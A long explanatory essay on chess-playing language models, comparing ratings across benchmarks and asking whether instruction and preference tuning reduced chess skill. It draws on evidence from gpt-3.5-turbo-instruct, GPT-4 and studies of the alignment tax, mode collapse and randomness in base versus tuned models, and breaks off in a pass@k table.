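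Claude Opus 4.5 is almost 700 points behind GPT-5.2 in this ranking, but the two are only about 60 points apart on the Glicko-2 leaderboard when both reason at high effort. The organisers ran every model with its provider's default settings. If Claude's default left reasoning off, that would explain much of the gap in this ranking, since Opus 4.5 scores over 800 points lower on the Glicko-2 leaderboard without reasoning.

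### Puzzles and questions

Puzzles test the choice of a single move, while full games mix many skills and can be decided by one blunder. The research group Epoch AI generated 100 puzzles for *Chess Puzzles* (2025). A program plays the first six moves of a game at random, and then Stockfish plays on at a randomly chosen strength. Epoch keeps positions where only one move is best, the weakened Stockfish missed it, and it isn't an obvious capture. The model receives the position in FEN and must name the best move. The positions appear nowhere else, so a model can't have memorised the answers.

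When Epoch published the benchmark in December 2025, no frontier model reached 40%. Five human players later tried 20 puzzles each.

| Player's rating | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2400 | 75% |
| 2265 | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% |
| 1700 | 47% |
| 2000 (online rating) | 40% |

The players' ratings predict their scores poorly, which is unsurprising because each player attempted only 20 puzzles. A score of 75% on 20 puzzles has a margin of error of about 19 points. These puzzles were also slightly harder than the full set, and the average AI model scored 5.4 points lower on them. The baseline is precise enough to distinguish a weak player from a strong one, but not to convert a model's score into a rating.

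Some early failures had little to do with chess. Auditors found that several versions of Claude often used up their token budgets without submitting a move, and Epoch counted these as wrong answers. In version 2 of the benchmark, from October 2026, Epoch prompts a model to continue if it stops early and asks for an immediate answer if the budget runs out. Scores stayed broadly similar after these changes.

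Newer models do well on a more lenient test. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) gave models 1,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess and accepted any first move that wasn't a serious mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 82.5% of the puzzles and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 81.9%. When they checked each model's whole predicted sequence of moves, these figures fell to 66.9% and 65.1%.

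ChessQA tests five kinds of chess understanding. The structural questions cover, for example, which squares a piece controls or the position after a list of moves. In the other four kinds, the model has to identify tactical patterns such as pins and forks, find the best move in a short puzzle, choose Stockfish's evaluation of a position from five options, or pick the one comment out of four that fits the board. GPT-5 with reasoning got 97% of the structural questions right but only 40% of the evaluations, where guessing would give 20%. Across all models, the short puzzles were hardest, with an average score of 17.4%.

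Wen and colleagues also examined GPT-5's wrong answers. Sometimes it invented a piece or put one on the wrong square. In other cases its analysis was sound but it then chose a different move, or it concluded that no answer existed when one did. Adding a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the prompt improved overall performance considerably. The list only repeats information already in the FEN, so some of the difficulty for these models is in reading the notation.

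### Why one model has several ratings

OpenAI's o3 appears in three of these tests.

| | LLM CHESS | Glicko-2 leaderboard | Kaggle Game Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Diagram on request | FEN and diagram | FEN |
| Move history | No | Yes | Yes |
| List of legal moves | On request | No | No |
| Attempts before a loss | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Opponents | Dragon engine | Maia, other engines and models | Other models |
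| Basis of the scale | Chess.com estimates for Dragon | Lichess Classical ratings | Lowest model at 0 |
| Rating of o3 | 758, at low effort | 1334 | 1009 |

Much of the difference between the first two ratings comes from where the scales start. The random mover is rated −122 in LLM CHESS and 400 on the Glicko-2 leaderboard, so o3 is 880 points above it on the first and 934 on the second. These gaps are so close partly by luck, since the interval for o3's Glicko-2 rating runs from 1079 to 1589 and the random mover's 400 was assigned rather than measured.

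Different starting points can't explain the gaps between Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings. At high effort, it has 2178 on the Glicko-2 leaderboard and 2201 in the games that Bhaskar and colleagues ran. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists it at 1869 on another leaderboard. On ChessBench it is the top model with only 1149, according to *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of the benchmark's results written by Anthropic's model Claude. GPT-5.5, however, is rated higher on ChessBench, with 1119, than on the Glicko-2 leaderboard, where it has between 378 and 523 depending on the effort. If the two scales differed only by a constant, both models would have their higher rating on the same one.

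Illegal moves could explain Gemini's low rating if its opponents were much weaker than it. ChessBench calculates coherence by multiplying the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal move. Gemini's coherence is 0.81, so at most 19% of its games contain an illegal move. If the true figure is 19% and each of those games counts as a loss, Gemini can't score more than 81%, which would put its rating only about 250 points above its opponents'. Against opponents rated 900, it would be rated about 1150 even if it won every other game. Against opponents of its own strength, the same forfeits would lower its rating by less than 70 points.

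Claude's summary doesn't include the opponents or the reasoning effort, so we can't tell which case applies. Reasoning effort alone could also be enough, since Gemini 3 Pro's ratings at its two settings differ by 1,340 points on the Glicko-2 leaderboard.

The summary offers a stronger explanation, that language models don't keep an adequate internal model of the board. Its main evidence is that a version of Claude Opus went from 8% legal moves to 73% when it received a list of the legal moves. But even with the list, it chose an illegal move more than a quarter of the time. A poor representation of the board can't easily explain that, because Claude could have copied any move from the list. At least some of the errors probably come from the answer format or from not using the list. GPT-5 also scored 97% on ChessQA's structural questions, which is evidence against a general inability to represent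 the board, although tracking the board through a whole game is harder.

The two high ratings for Gemini agree, but this is limited evidence that they are accurate. Bhaskar and colleagues had each model play four games against each of eight engines with Lichess-based ratings from 1978 to 2865. The formula that Kolasani and colleagues use gives a margin of error of about ±175 points for a player at Gemini's level after 32 games against these opponents. The ratings of weaker models are even less reliable. GPT-5.6 Luna is rated 1822 in this test, which corresponds to about 3 points out of 32, but only 735 on the Glicko-2 leaderboard at the same effort. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 2071 in the test and 1587 on the leaderboard.

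For comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues report a median Lichess blitz rating of 2730 for Grandmasters and 2470 for FIDE Masters, who are two titles lower. General-purpose models are well below titled players even on the higher estimates. Some specialised language models are far stronger, such as the researchers' own QUEEN, which they connected to a chess engine's neural network.

### From a tuned model's rating to its base model

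A high rating shows that a tuned model can play well under the conditions of the test, but not that its base model could. A reasoning model can compare several moves and check whether each is legal, and it may have learned to do this during reinforcement learning rather than from game records. Google's models lead most of the recent rankings, but outsiders can't tell whether this is because Google used more chess games in pretraining, included chess in later training, or built models that reason better.

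Low ratings are even harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 was rated 487 at one setting and 1430 at another, so a test at the first setting alone would have missed an ability that was plainly available. The 487 rating therefore doesn't show that tuning removed anything, or that the base model's skill is hidden in the tuned model, since long reasoning could make up for poor immediate move choices without bringing back any skill from pretraining.

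Ratings with reasoning off are the most relevant to the 2023 argument, because the model then has to produce a move almost immediately, as a base model does when it continues a game record. GPT-5.2 is rated only 645 and Claude Opus 4.5 only 175, while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, from 2023, still leads the leaderboard's models without reasoning at 1643. Any of the four explanations for a weak tuned model could account for these low ratings, and telling them apart requires games played by the base models.

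## Chess played by base models and by their tuned versions

Companies rarely release the base versions of their largest models, so few people have seen one play chess. The belief that tuning ruins chess began with a comparison of OpenAI products in September 2023. Later tests confirmed that these products play chess at very different levels, but the reason is much less clear because, besides tuning, they differ in the prompts they accept and probably in the number of chess games in their training data.

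### The discovery

Slatton first tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4, hoping for a rating of about 1000. He gave the model long instructions and descriptions of the board and let it reason step by step, but it lost even to the depth-one engine. On 18 September 2023 he reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at about 1800, but he had changed the prompt as well as the model. The new prompt imitated the record of a grandmaster game, and someone who replied to him also recommended a prompt close to a bare list of moves.

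Slatton had another reason to suspect RLHF. Boris Power, an OpenAI employee, had given a rating of "around 1800", which Slatton took to be GPT-4's, and added that he knew of no publication about it. If GPT-4 reached 1800 inside OpenAI but couldn't beat a one-move search in Slatton's bot, the tuning was an obvious possible cause.

Other people soon got similar results. One programmer, whose figures Slatton passed on, had the instruct model play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and 99.7% of its roughly 8,000 moves were legal. Carlini connected the model to a Lichess account so that anyone could challenge it. It beat him, and it made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand.

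### Acher's 878 games

In the most thorough early replication, *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) spent his $100 budget on 878 games with four OpenAI models. The models played against an opponent that chose moves at random and against Stockfish at several skill levels, with estimated ratings from 1300 to 2000.

The completion models received PGN headers for an imaginary world championship game, followed by the moves so far. The chat models received an instruction to play as a top grandmaster, and then each move as a separate message. These are the results against Stockfish:

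| Model | Interface | Games | Games with an illegal move | Rating, all games | Rating, legal games only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 439 | 16% | 1696 | 1743 |
| gpt-4 | Chat | 94 | 32% | 1305 | 1371 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 93% | – | – |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 52 | 98% | – | – |

Acher's overall estimate of the instruct model's rating is 1750, plus or minus 50, at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next token. The rating fell from 1742 to 1519 at temperature 0.8, which makes the choice more random. Changing the player names and ratings in the headers made almost no difference (1752 against 1742), which supports Carlini's guess that such details matter little.

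The 16% figure overstates how often the instruct model broke the rules. In 53 of the 70 games with an "illegal move", the model wrote "1-0" or the start of it, which is how PGN records a win for White. The model was playing Black in nearly all of these games. Acher checked 48 of the positions with Stockfish and found that White had a forced mate or a large advantage in 44, where a human player could reasonably have resigned. Acher's headers also listed the result as 1-0, so the model had been told in advance that White won. Carlini's headers listed a draw, which may be one reason he saw no illegal moves.

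Most of the remaining errors were pawn promotions that left out the letter for the new piece, or the start of a written comment. Acher calculates that if a program corrected all of these, only 1.4% of the games would still contain an illegal move.

Almost all of GPT-4's errors, by contrast, were real violations of the rules, and they made up 0.66% of its moves. They don't explain its low rating, though, because leaving out every game with an illegal move still puts GPT-4 372 points behind the instruct model. That comparison slightly favors the instruct model because it also leaves out the games that model "resigned" in lost positions, but counting those games as losses only reduces the gap to 325 points.

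Acher concluded that training for chat makes GPT worse at chess and called his results the first solid evidence of this kind. He also listed other possible explanations, including a bad prompt and different chess data.

The prompts were far from equivalent. In Acher's example of the chat format, every move is a message from the user, including the model's own moves, so the user appeared to be playing both sides. The limit of five or six tokens per reply also cut off any answer that began with an explanation. In GPT-4's favour, Acher completed its pawn promotions automatically, which he didn't do for the instruct model. These differences make the 372 points an unreliable measure of the damage from tuning, though they don't show how GPT-4 would have done with a better prompt.

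### The same models on a 2026 leaderboard

The Glicko-2 leaderboard includes several of these old models. The last column of the table is calculated from the legal-move rates, assuming that errors are independent and that a model forfeits after two illegal attempts at the same move.

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Legal on first attempt | Expected 40-move games without a forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
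| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Random mover | 400 | fixed | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 86.9% | 50% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | −250 | −338 to −162 | 75.6% | 9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | −500 | −588 to −412 | 47.8% | almost none |

The instruct model leads the other non-reasoning models by almost 1,000 points, but the chat models' ratings mostly reflect forfeits. GPT-4's rating of 6 implies that it would score about 9% against the random mover. In Acher's games, it scored 69% against a random mover, even though he allowed no second attempt after an illegal move, and it scored 58.5 out of 59 in the games without illegal moves. GPT-4's legal moves were clearly much better than random ones.

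GPT-4 made illegal moves about twenty times as often on the leaderboard as in Acher's games against Stockfish. Some of the difference could come from the leaderboard's weaker opponents, who produce stranger positions, or from a different version of GPT-4. The prompt format probably matters too. The leaderboard adds a FEN and a diagram to the move history and asks for a move in coordinates, such as e2e4, while Acher used only ordinary chess notation. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's rating at around 1000 when it is correctly prompted, much higher than these ratings suggest.

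The leaderboard's maintainer describes a single input format for all models. But the instruct model can't have received it as a chat message, because it works only with OpenAI's older completions interface, according to the company's *gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct*. It's fairly likely that the model received a plain game record instead, since its legal-move rate is very high and Carlini found that it played well only with the full game text. If so, the 1,637-point gap between it and GPT-4 reflects differences in both the models and the prompts, as Acher's gap does.

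Outsiders may no longer be able to separate the two, because OpenAI scheduled the instruct model for shutdown on 28 September 2026, along with two other old models, babbage-002 and davinci-002. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also lists many chat models from the same period for shutdown in 2026.

### Two tuned completion models

The instruct model was not a base model, as Carlini pointed out. According to Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024), OpenAI calls it an InstructGPT-class model, so it had probably been through preference tuning as well as instruction tuning. Its success therefore suggests that a model can go through preference tuning and still play chess at club level.

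Chat tuning may still harm chess ability more than the older kind of tuning, because chat models may have been tuned more and moved further from plain text. This hypothesis is reasonable but narrower than the claim that spread in 2023.

The chat explanation looks incomplete because text-davinci-003, the other completion model in Acher's test, also had no chat format but played badly. Given the same PGN prompt as the instruct model, it made an illegal move in 72 of its 73 games, after an average of only 12 moves. The instruct model played at 1750, though Microsoft's *gpt-35-turbo-16k* describes the two models as having similar capabilities. A completion interface therefore isn't enough for good chess. The most natural explanation is that the models' training data contained different amounts of chess, but OpenAI hasn't published what either model was trained on.

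OpenAI has not said whether gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct come from the same base model, though the shared name suggests it. If they do, the large gap between them would be good evidence that tuning and prompt format together can make a strong chess model play very badly. Otherwise, gpt-3.5-turbo may never have been strong at chess.

### The games in GPT-4's training data

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper, used chess puzzles as one test of whether weak models can supervise stronger ones. Its appendix says that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data came from players rated 1800 or higher, so it would be unsurprising if the base model played at around 1800.

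The same appendix describes one of the few published chess tests of large commercial base models. Burns and colleagues gave 5,000 Lichess puzzles to base models of many sizes from the GPT-4 family. Each prompt listed the moves that led to the position, and the model had to continue with the best move. Without chess fine-tuning, accuracy rose with model size, and Burns and colleagues call the result a strong baseline. Fine-tuning the models on easy puzzles raised their average score but didn't help on puzzles rated 2000 or above. This suggests that prompting with a plain list of moves already drew out much of the base models' ability on hard puzzles.

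The examples in the appendix repeat the move number before Black's move, as in "1. d4 1... Nf6". Ordinary PGN leaves out the second number, but Burns and colleagues say they followed the format of the pretraining data. Acher also repeated the number in his chat messages, so the notation itself was probably not GPT-4's problem in his test.

This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 could play well before its tuning. If Slatton understood Power's figure of 1800 correctly, the loss would be about 500 points, since Acher rated the tuned model at 1305. But the 1800 comes from a remark without a published method, and the 1305 comes from a chat prompt with a strange format. It's unclear how much of the loss is due to the tuning and how much to the prompt.

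It also doesn't apply to the instruct model. Burns and colleagues state that their model series excludes GPT-3.5, so we can only guess what chess data the instruct model was trained on. Willison thought in November 2024 that chess data explained why only OpenAI's models had shown any talent for the game. The 2026 leaderboard fits this reasonably well. Among the models it lists with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are rated above the random mover's 400, and no model from another company is.

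### The rumour of a hidden engine

If OpenAI had secretly connected the instruct model to a chess program, these results would not be evidence about language models. In *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, a Hacker News thread opened by crescit_eundo, one commenter, scott_w, suspected that the model had only learned to recognise a chess game and pass it to an engine. Another, swiftcoder, thought OpenAI had given chess special treatment because it was a benchmark worth winning, then stopped when the publicity faded.

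The model was almost certainly not using a chess engine. An engine would not have copied the Bongcloud or done worse on Carlini's puzzles because of strange game histories. Carlini also found that the model solved some puzzles rated around 2600 but, in some trivial ones, failed to push a pawn that any beginner would push.

Acher's data are further evidence that the model itself chose the moves, rather than a separate chess program. The model sometimes wrote the beginning of a clock annotation or a comment instead of a move, as you would expect from a model that continues PGN files. Its rating also fell by over 200 points when he raised the temperature, which should have no obvious effect on a separate chess program. OpenAI could have built a weak engine that imitates this behavior, but there is no reason to think it did.

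Special training is harder to rule out. A commenter in Slatton's thread pointed out that OpenAI's public collection of model tests had gained a chess test about six months earlier. A test isn't training data, and its existence is weak evidence of what the company did with it. But OpenAI filtered the chess games in GPT-4's training data by rating, so chess got some deliberate attention. That attention doesn't make the instruct model's ability less real, but it means other companies' base models may not have the same ability.

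### Thirteen models from several companies

In November 2024, the blogger dynomight had 13 models play chess against Stockfish at its weakest level. Best of AI's *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (2024), a summary of the test, lists models from the Llama, Qwen, Command R, Gemma and GPT families, and the reasoning model o1-mini. One instruct model played excellently, and the other 12 models did badly.

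Some of the open models came in both a base and a tuned version, so comparing them tested the tuning explanation more directly than anything from 2023. *Rauno's Shortform* reports that the gap between the two versions was much smaller than the gap between OpenAI's instruct and chat models. The base models were also bad at chess.

A small gap between a base model and its tuned version is hard to interpret if the base model already loses nearly every game. Tuning can't make its results much worse, so the test would miss even severe damage to its chess ability. The result still counts against the idea that all large base models play good chess before tuning.

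The prompt is also a problem. A reply to Rauno objected that dynomight had given the base models instructions, when the usual way to test a base model is to let it complete a text. A base model might continue an instruction about chess with more instructions, or with a web page about chess. Hackaday mentions that every model received the same query. This gives an advantage to models that have learned to obey queries. The base models might have done better with a bare game record.

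dynomight offered four explanations for the results.

The first explanation was that large enough base models can play chess, but instruction tuning destroys the ability. This could be true only if the open base models were too small or the prompt failed to bring out their ability. GPT-4 is the best example in favour of this explanation, because of its training data and Power's remark.

The second possible explanation was that OpenAI trained the instruct model on more chess games. This is the simplest explanation for its lead over the open models and text-davinci-003. It doesn't explain why GPT-4's chat version, which had plenty of good games to learn from, played worse than the instruct model in Acher's test.

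The third possibility was a difference in architecture. There is little reason to believe this, because all these models are transformers, a kind of network that can learn chess well with enough training on it. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a transformer trained for chess that reaches a rating of 1890 before any fine-tuning on an individual player's games.

The fourth explanation was that different kinds of data compete for a model's limited capacity. If chess is only a tiny part of the training data, the model may predict better on average by using that capacity for other text. Adding other text should then make the model worse at chess, at least until the developer makes the model larger. The second explanation is similar but doesn't imply this, because under it only the number of games matters.

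The tuning and data explanations are compatible. A developer might include many chess games in the training data and then make the model worse at using them through tuning, as may have happened with GPT-4. The data explanation alone is probably enough for most of the open models. Willison reports that within a week dynomight had also found prompts that made chat models play much better, so the first results understated how well at least some of them can play.

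### What a clean comparison would need

Newer work hasn't filled the gap. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-7B Base with its tuned version, Qwen2.5-7B Instruct. The tuned model scored higher on chess and was better at giving answers in the required form. But the prompts were requests that gave the position in FEN and a list of legal moves, so the base model again had to respond to instructions as an assistant would, and its lower score could easily come from the format.

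A fair test still has to give both models both kinds of prompt. Kolasani and colleagues criticise earlier chess research for using few models and idealised PGN prompts. That is a good objection if the goal is to measure how well a model follows instructions during a game. But an idealised prompt is the right choice for finding out what the weights contain, as long as both the base and tuned models get it.

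The base model must also play chess reasonably well, or there is no skill for tuning to damage. This is an obstacle because the models with the most open training don't necessarily have the most chess in their data. Olmo 3's developers have published the model at every stage of training, so testers could find the stage at which any loss begins, but they would first have to check that the base version can play from a game record. If it can't, researchers could train it further on chess games and then apply the usual chat tuning.

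*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) shows how to control the chess data used in training. It first trains its models on about 54 billion tokens of Lichess blitz and rapid games played in 2022, with the players' average ratings spread evenly from 800 to 3000. It then trains them on 156,000 puzzles, sorted by difficulty. Because both datasets are known, a researcher can tell what a model could have learned at each stage. But the dispute about chat models is over the effect of later training on subjects other than chess. To test that, the puzzles would have to be replaced with ordinary conversations that contain no chess.

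The same goes for the version of *CHSM8* trained with DPO, which users can ask to play like a named player. It shows that preference tuning can be applied to a chess model, but its training preferences concern chess moves, whereas raters of chat models mostly judge prose.

Detecting a modest loss of playing strength takes many full games. The fine-tuned models in *CHSM8* each played 1,000 games against Stockfish, and the margin of error was still about 19 rating points either way. At 40 moves per game, that is 40,000 moves for each model and prompt. Puzzles need only one move each, and 5,000 of them give a margin of error of at most 1.4 percentage points. They also make it easy to give both models the same positions.

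With open weights, a researcher can read the probability that each model gives to every legal move. Ideal preference tuning that ignores chess would leave the ratios between these probabilities unchanged for the same prompt. If the tuned model's ratios had shifted toward weaker moves, the tuning would have changed its chess as well as its conversational style. If the ratios were unchanged but the tuned model had a low legal-move rate, that would suggest a problem with the format rather than with its chess.

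Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested the base GPT-4 model on 5,000 chess puzzles, each given as a plain list of moves. Testing the tuned GPT-4 on the same puzzles would complete the comparison. Giving it the same text once as a raw completion prompt and once as a chat message would show how much of its weakness came from the tuning and how much from the chat format.

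## Base and tuned models compared on other abilities

Researchers have compared base and tuned models on many tasks besides chess, often with better controls. If tuning regularly damages skills that raters ignore, it is more likely to have damaged chess skill too. Tuned models have lost some skills and kept others almost unchanged. They also often give a much narrower range of answers than their base models.

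### The alignment tax

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT with instruction tuning followed by RLHF. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But RLHF also lowered the model's scores on several standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an alignment tax. These are the scores of the largest models, with a few worked examples in the prompt:

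| Test | GPT-3 | Instruction tuning only | With RLHF | With RLHF and pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passage questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

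The last column shows the results when they also kept training the model to predict text from GPT-3's pretraining data during the reinforcement learning. This recovered most of the lost performance, and raters liked the answers just as much.

Strengthening the KL penalty worked much less well than adding pretraining text. On a small model, a penalty 100 times the default still didn't fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it lowered the reward significantly. This fits the theory, because the penalty applies only to the tuning prompts, while pretraining text covers everything the base model learned, including any chess games. If OpenAI tuned gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in the same way, the added text could have helped preserve its chess ability, but the company hasn't published its tuning method.

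Some of the loss came from the test format. With no examples in the prompt, instruction tuning cut the DROP score from 27.5 to 15.8. With four example passages, the instruction-tuned model slightly beat GPT-3. DROP's scoring penalises extra words, so the model probably gave overly long answers when it had no examples to follow. After RLHF, however, the model scored only 27.8 even with examples, so format is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

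In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) describe narrower losses, which they call capability forgetting, in a commercial Chinese chatbot. After RLHF, the model sometimes produced invalid JSON, a strict data format that other programs read. It also called itself "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM. They reduced the problem by adding next-token training on a small set of human-written answers. Chess notation is also a strict format, so a similar loss could make a model's moves unreadable even if the moves themselves were no worse.

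The same tuning did little for reasoning. In creative writing, human judges preferred the RLHF version in 40% of comparisons and the older, instruction-tuned version in 8%. In maths the figures were 16% and 14%, and the rest were ties. Hou and colleagues think the tuning helped reasoning less because people's preferences have more to do with style and formatting than with deep thinking.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that RLHF made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, was the best remedy but left a slight loss.

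### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base and tuned versions of GPT-4 on the multiple-choice parts of more than two dozen exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the tuned model 74.0%. Scores on some exams rose and others fell, but many exams were short. The microeconomics score, for example, fell from 90.0% to 76.7%, a difference of four questions out of 30.

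This comparison is much fairer than the chess ones because OpenAI gave the models example questions with worked explanations, which showed the base model what kind of answer to produce. OpenAI didn't compare the two versions on essay questions because the way it asked them probably favoured the tuned model.

The tuning that may have lowered GPT-4's chess rating by several hundred points therefore left its average exam score unchanged. Perhaps tuning harms chess skill more easily than exam knowledge, since exam subjects are closer to what users ask about. But the exam result also makes it more likely that the chat prompt caused much of the chess gap, because GPT-4's average score didn't fall when the prompt suited both versions.

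Tuning damaged GPT-4's calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 60%, about 60% of them are correct. The base model was very well calibrated on a set of multiple-choice questions, and the tuned model was significantly worse. A model can lose calibration without losing knowledge. For example, if tuning raised those 60% probabilities to 90% but the model still chose the same answers, its accuracy on those questions would stay at 60%.

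The loss of calibration also depends partly on how the model is asked for its confidence. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that the confidence GPT-4 stated in words was much better calibrated than the probabilities it gave to its answers. But GPT-4's probabilities were still useful in some settings. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96 were correct 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

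### The cost of safety training

Safety training can make reasoning models worse at reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied models that were trained to reason and then trained for safety. The reasoning training made them less safe, and the safety training restored their safety but reduced their reasoning ability. According to the trustworthiness survey, when researchers tried two sets of safety data on one model, the set that made it safer also harmed its other abilities more.

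The survey defines the tax as something that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which seems too strong. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in a model's reasoning score, so a model whose score doesn't drop has no tax. Its method uses reinforcement learning with several automatic checks, and is meant to make models safer without reducing their general ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other ways to reduce the tax, such as using safety examples with shorter reasoning or freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning.

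Safety training might lower a model's reasoning score by making it reason more briefly or give up sooner, so a lower score doesn't show that the ability is gone.

### Games that reward unpredictable play

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that tuning can make a model worse at games. West and Potts compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's own Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, an open recipe that applies instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

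In rock-paper-scissors, a predictable player loses to anyone who spots the pattern. If a player chooses rock 50% of the time, scissors 30% and paper 20%, an opponent who knows this can play paper every round, winning 50% of the rounds, losing 30% and tying 20%. The player can avoid this only by choosing each move a third of the time, with no pattern from one round to the next. Then no opponent can expect to win more rounds than they lose.

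Each model played 500 games of ten rounds. The opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities for its next move and played the move that beat the most likely one. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. A perfectly random player would win six rounds out of seven. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

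| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, instruction tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

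The base model did best in every column. The opponent wins exactly when the model makes its most likely choice, so a model's loss rate also measures how predictable it is. In rock-paper-scissors, the large base model lost 49% of its rounds and the large Llama-Instruct lost 67%. The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern.

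These results separate the effects of instruction tuning and preference tuning, which the chess comparisons couldn't do. In hide-and-seek, instruction tuning lowered the large model's score by 45 points, and preference tuning with DPO lowered it by another 36. In rock-paper-scissors, the drops were 6 and 13 points. Preference tuning clearly did harm, but much of the decline had already happened during instruction tuning.

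Calling this a lost skill is a bit misleading, because a model that ignored the rules and named moves at random would get the best possible score. The base models may have done well partly because they had weaker preferences among moves. The opponent also had access to the model's exact probabilities, which a human opponent wouldn't have.

The results don't apply directly to chess either. Both chess players can see the whole board, so a player who always finds the best move loses nothing by being predictable. Tuning could therefore make a model very bad at rock-paper-scissors without making it worse at chess.

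West and Potts found the same loss of randomness outside games. When they asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the tuned models chose 7 far too often. The base models also chose 7 most often, but their choices were much more even. In lists of ten random numbers, the tuned models usually didn't repeat any number, though a truly random list would have no repeats only about once in 650 tries. The base models' lists most often had three repeats, which is also the most common result for truly random lists.

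They also held poetry contests between the large base model and two of the tuned models. For each of four topics, people compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. A poem by the base model won for originality on all four topics, for pleasantness on none and for overall preference on one. Preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). Four topics are not many, but the result suggests why training on preferences might favour pleasant, conventional poems.

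### Why answers become less varied

Researchers call this narrowing "mode collapse", and it still affects fairly recent models. The LessWrong post *Training language models for controlled stochasticity* reports that Qwen3 picks Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the preference data, arguing that raters have a "typicality bias", a systematic preference for familiar text. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), raters tend to prefer answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among equally correct answers. More preference data wouldn't fix this, because even a perfect reward model would learn the same bias.

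A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of α times the logarithm of the base model's probability. The formula for ideal preference tuning then raises the base model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β and rescales them. If a base model plays rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, and α is four times β, the tuned model plays rock 68% of the time. The same sharpening would make a well-calibrated model overconfident.

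Typicality bias can't be the whole explanation, because instruction tuning, which doesn't use preference data, also made Llama 3.1 more predictable. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that instruction tuning can make answers either less or more varied than they should be, depending on the model and the data.

Much of the missing variety comes back when the user asks for it. *Verbalized Sampling* prompts the model for several answers and a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as a plain request for many answers, and sometimes worse. In up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% when also asked for probabilities. The tuned model could still produce these answers, so tuning had hidden them rather than removed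 them.

*PRISM* (2026) explains that if a model keeps returning to the same few solutions, drawing more samples is less likely to turn up a rare but better one. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists ways to prevent this repetition in training, such as keeping good but unusual answers in the preference data or rewarding novelty directly.

### Counting success over many attempts

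The usual measure of what a model can do with repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for the suppressed chess moves.

Suppose a base model solves task A 5% of the time and task B 50% of the time. After tuning, it never solves task A but solves task B 90% of the time. These are the averages over the two tasks:

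| Attempts (k) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.495 |
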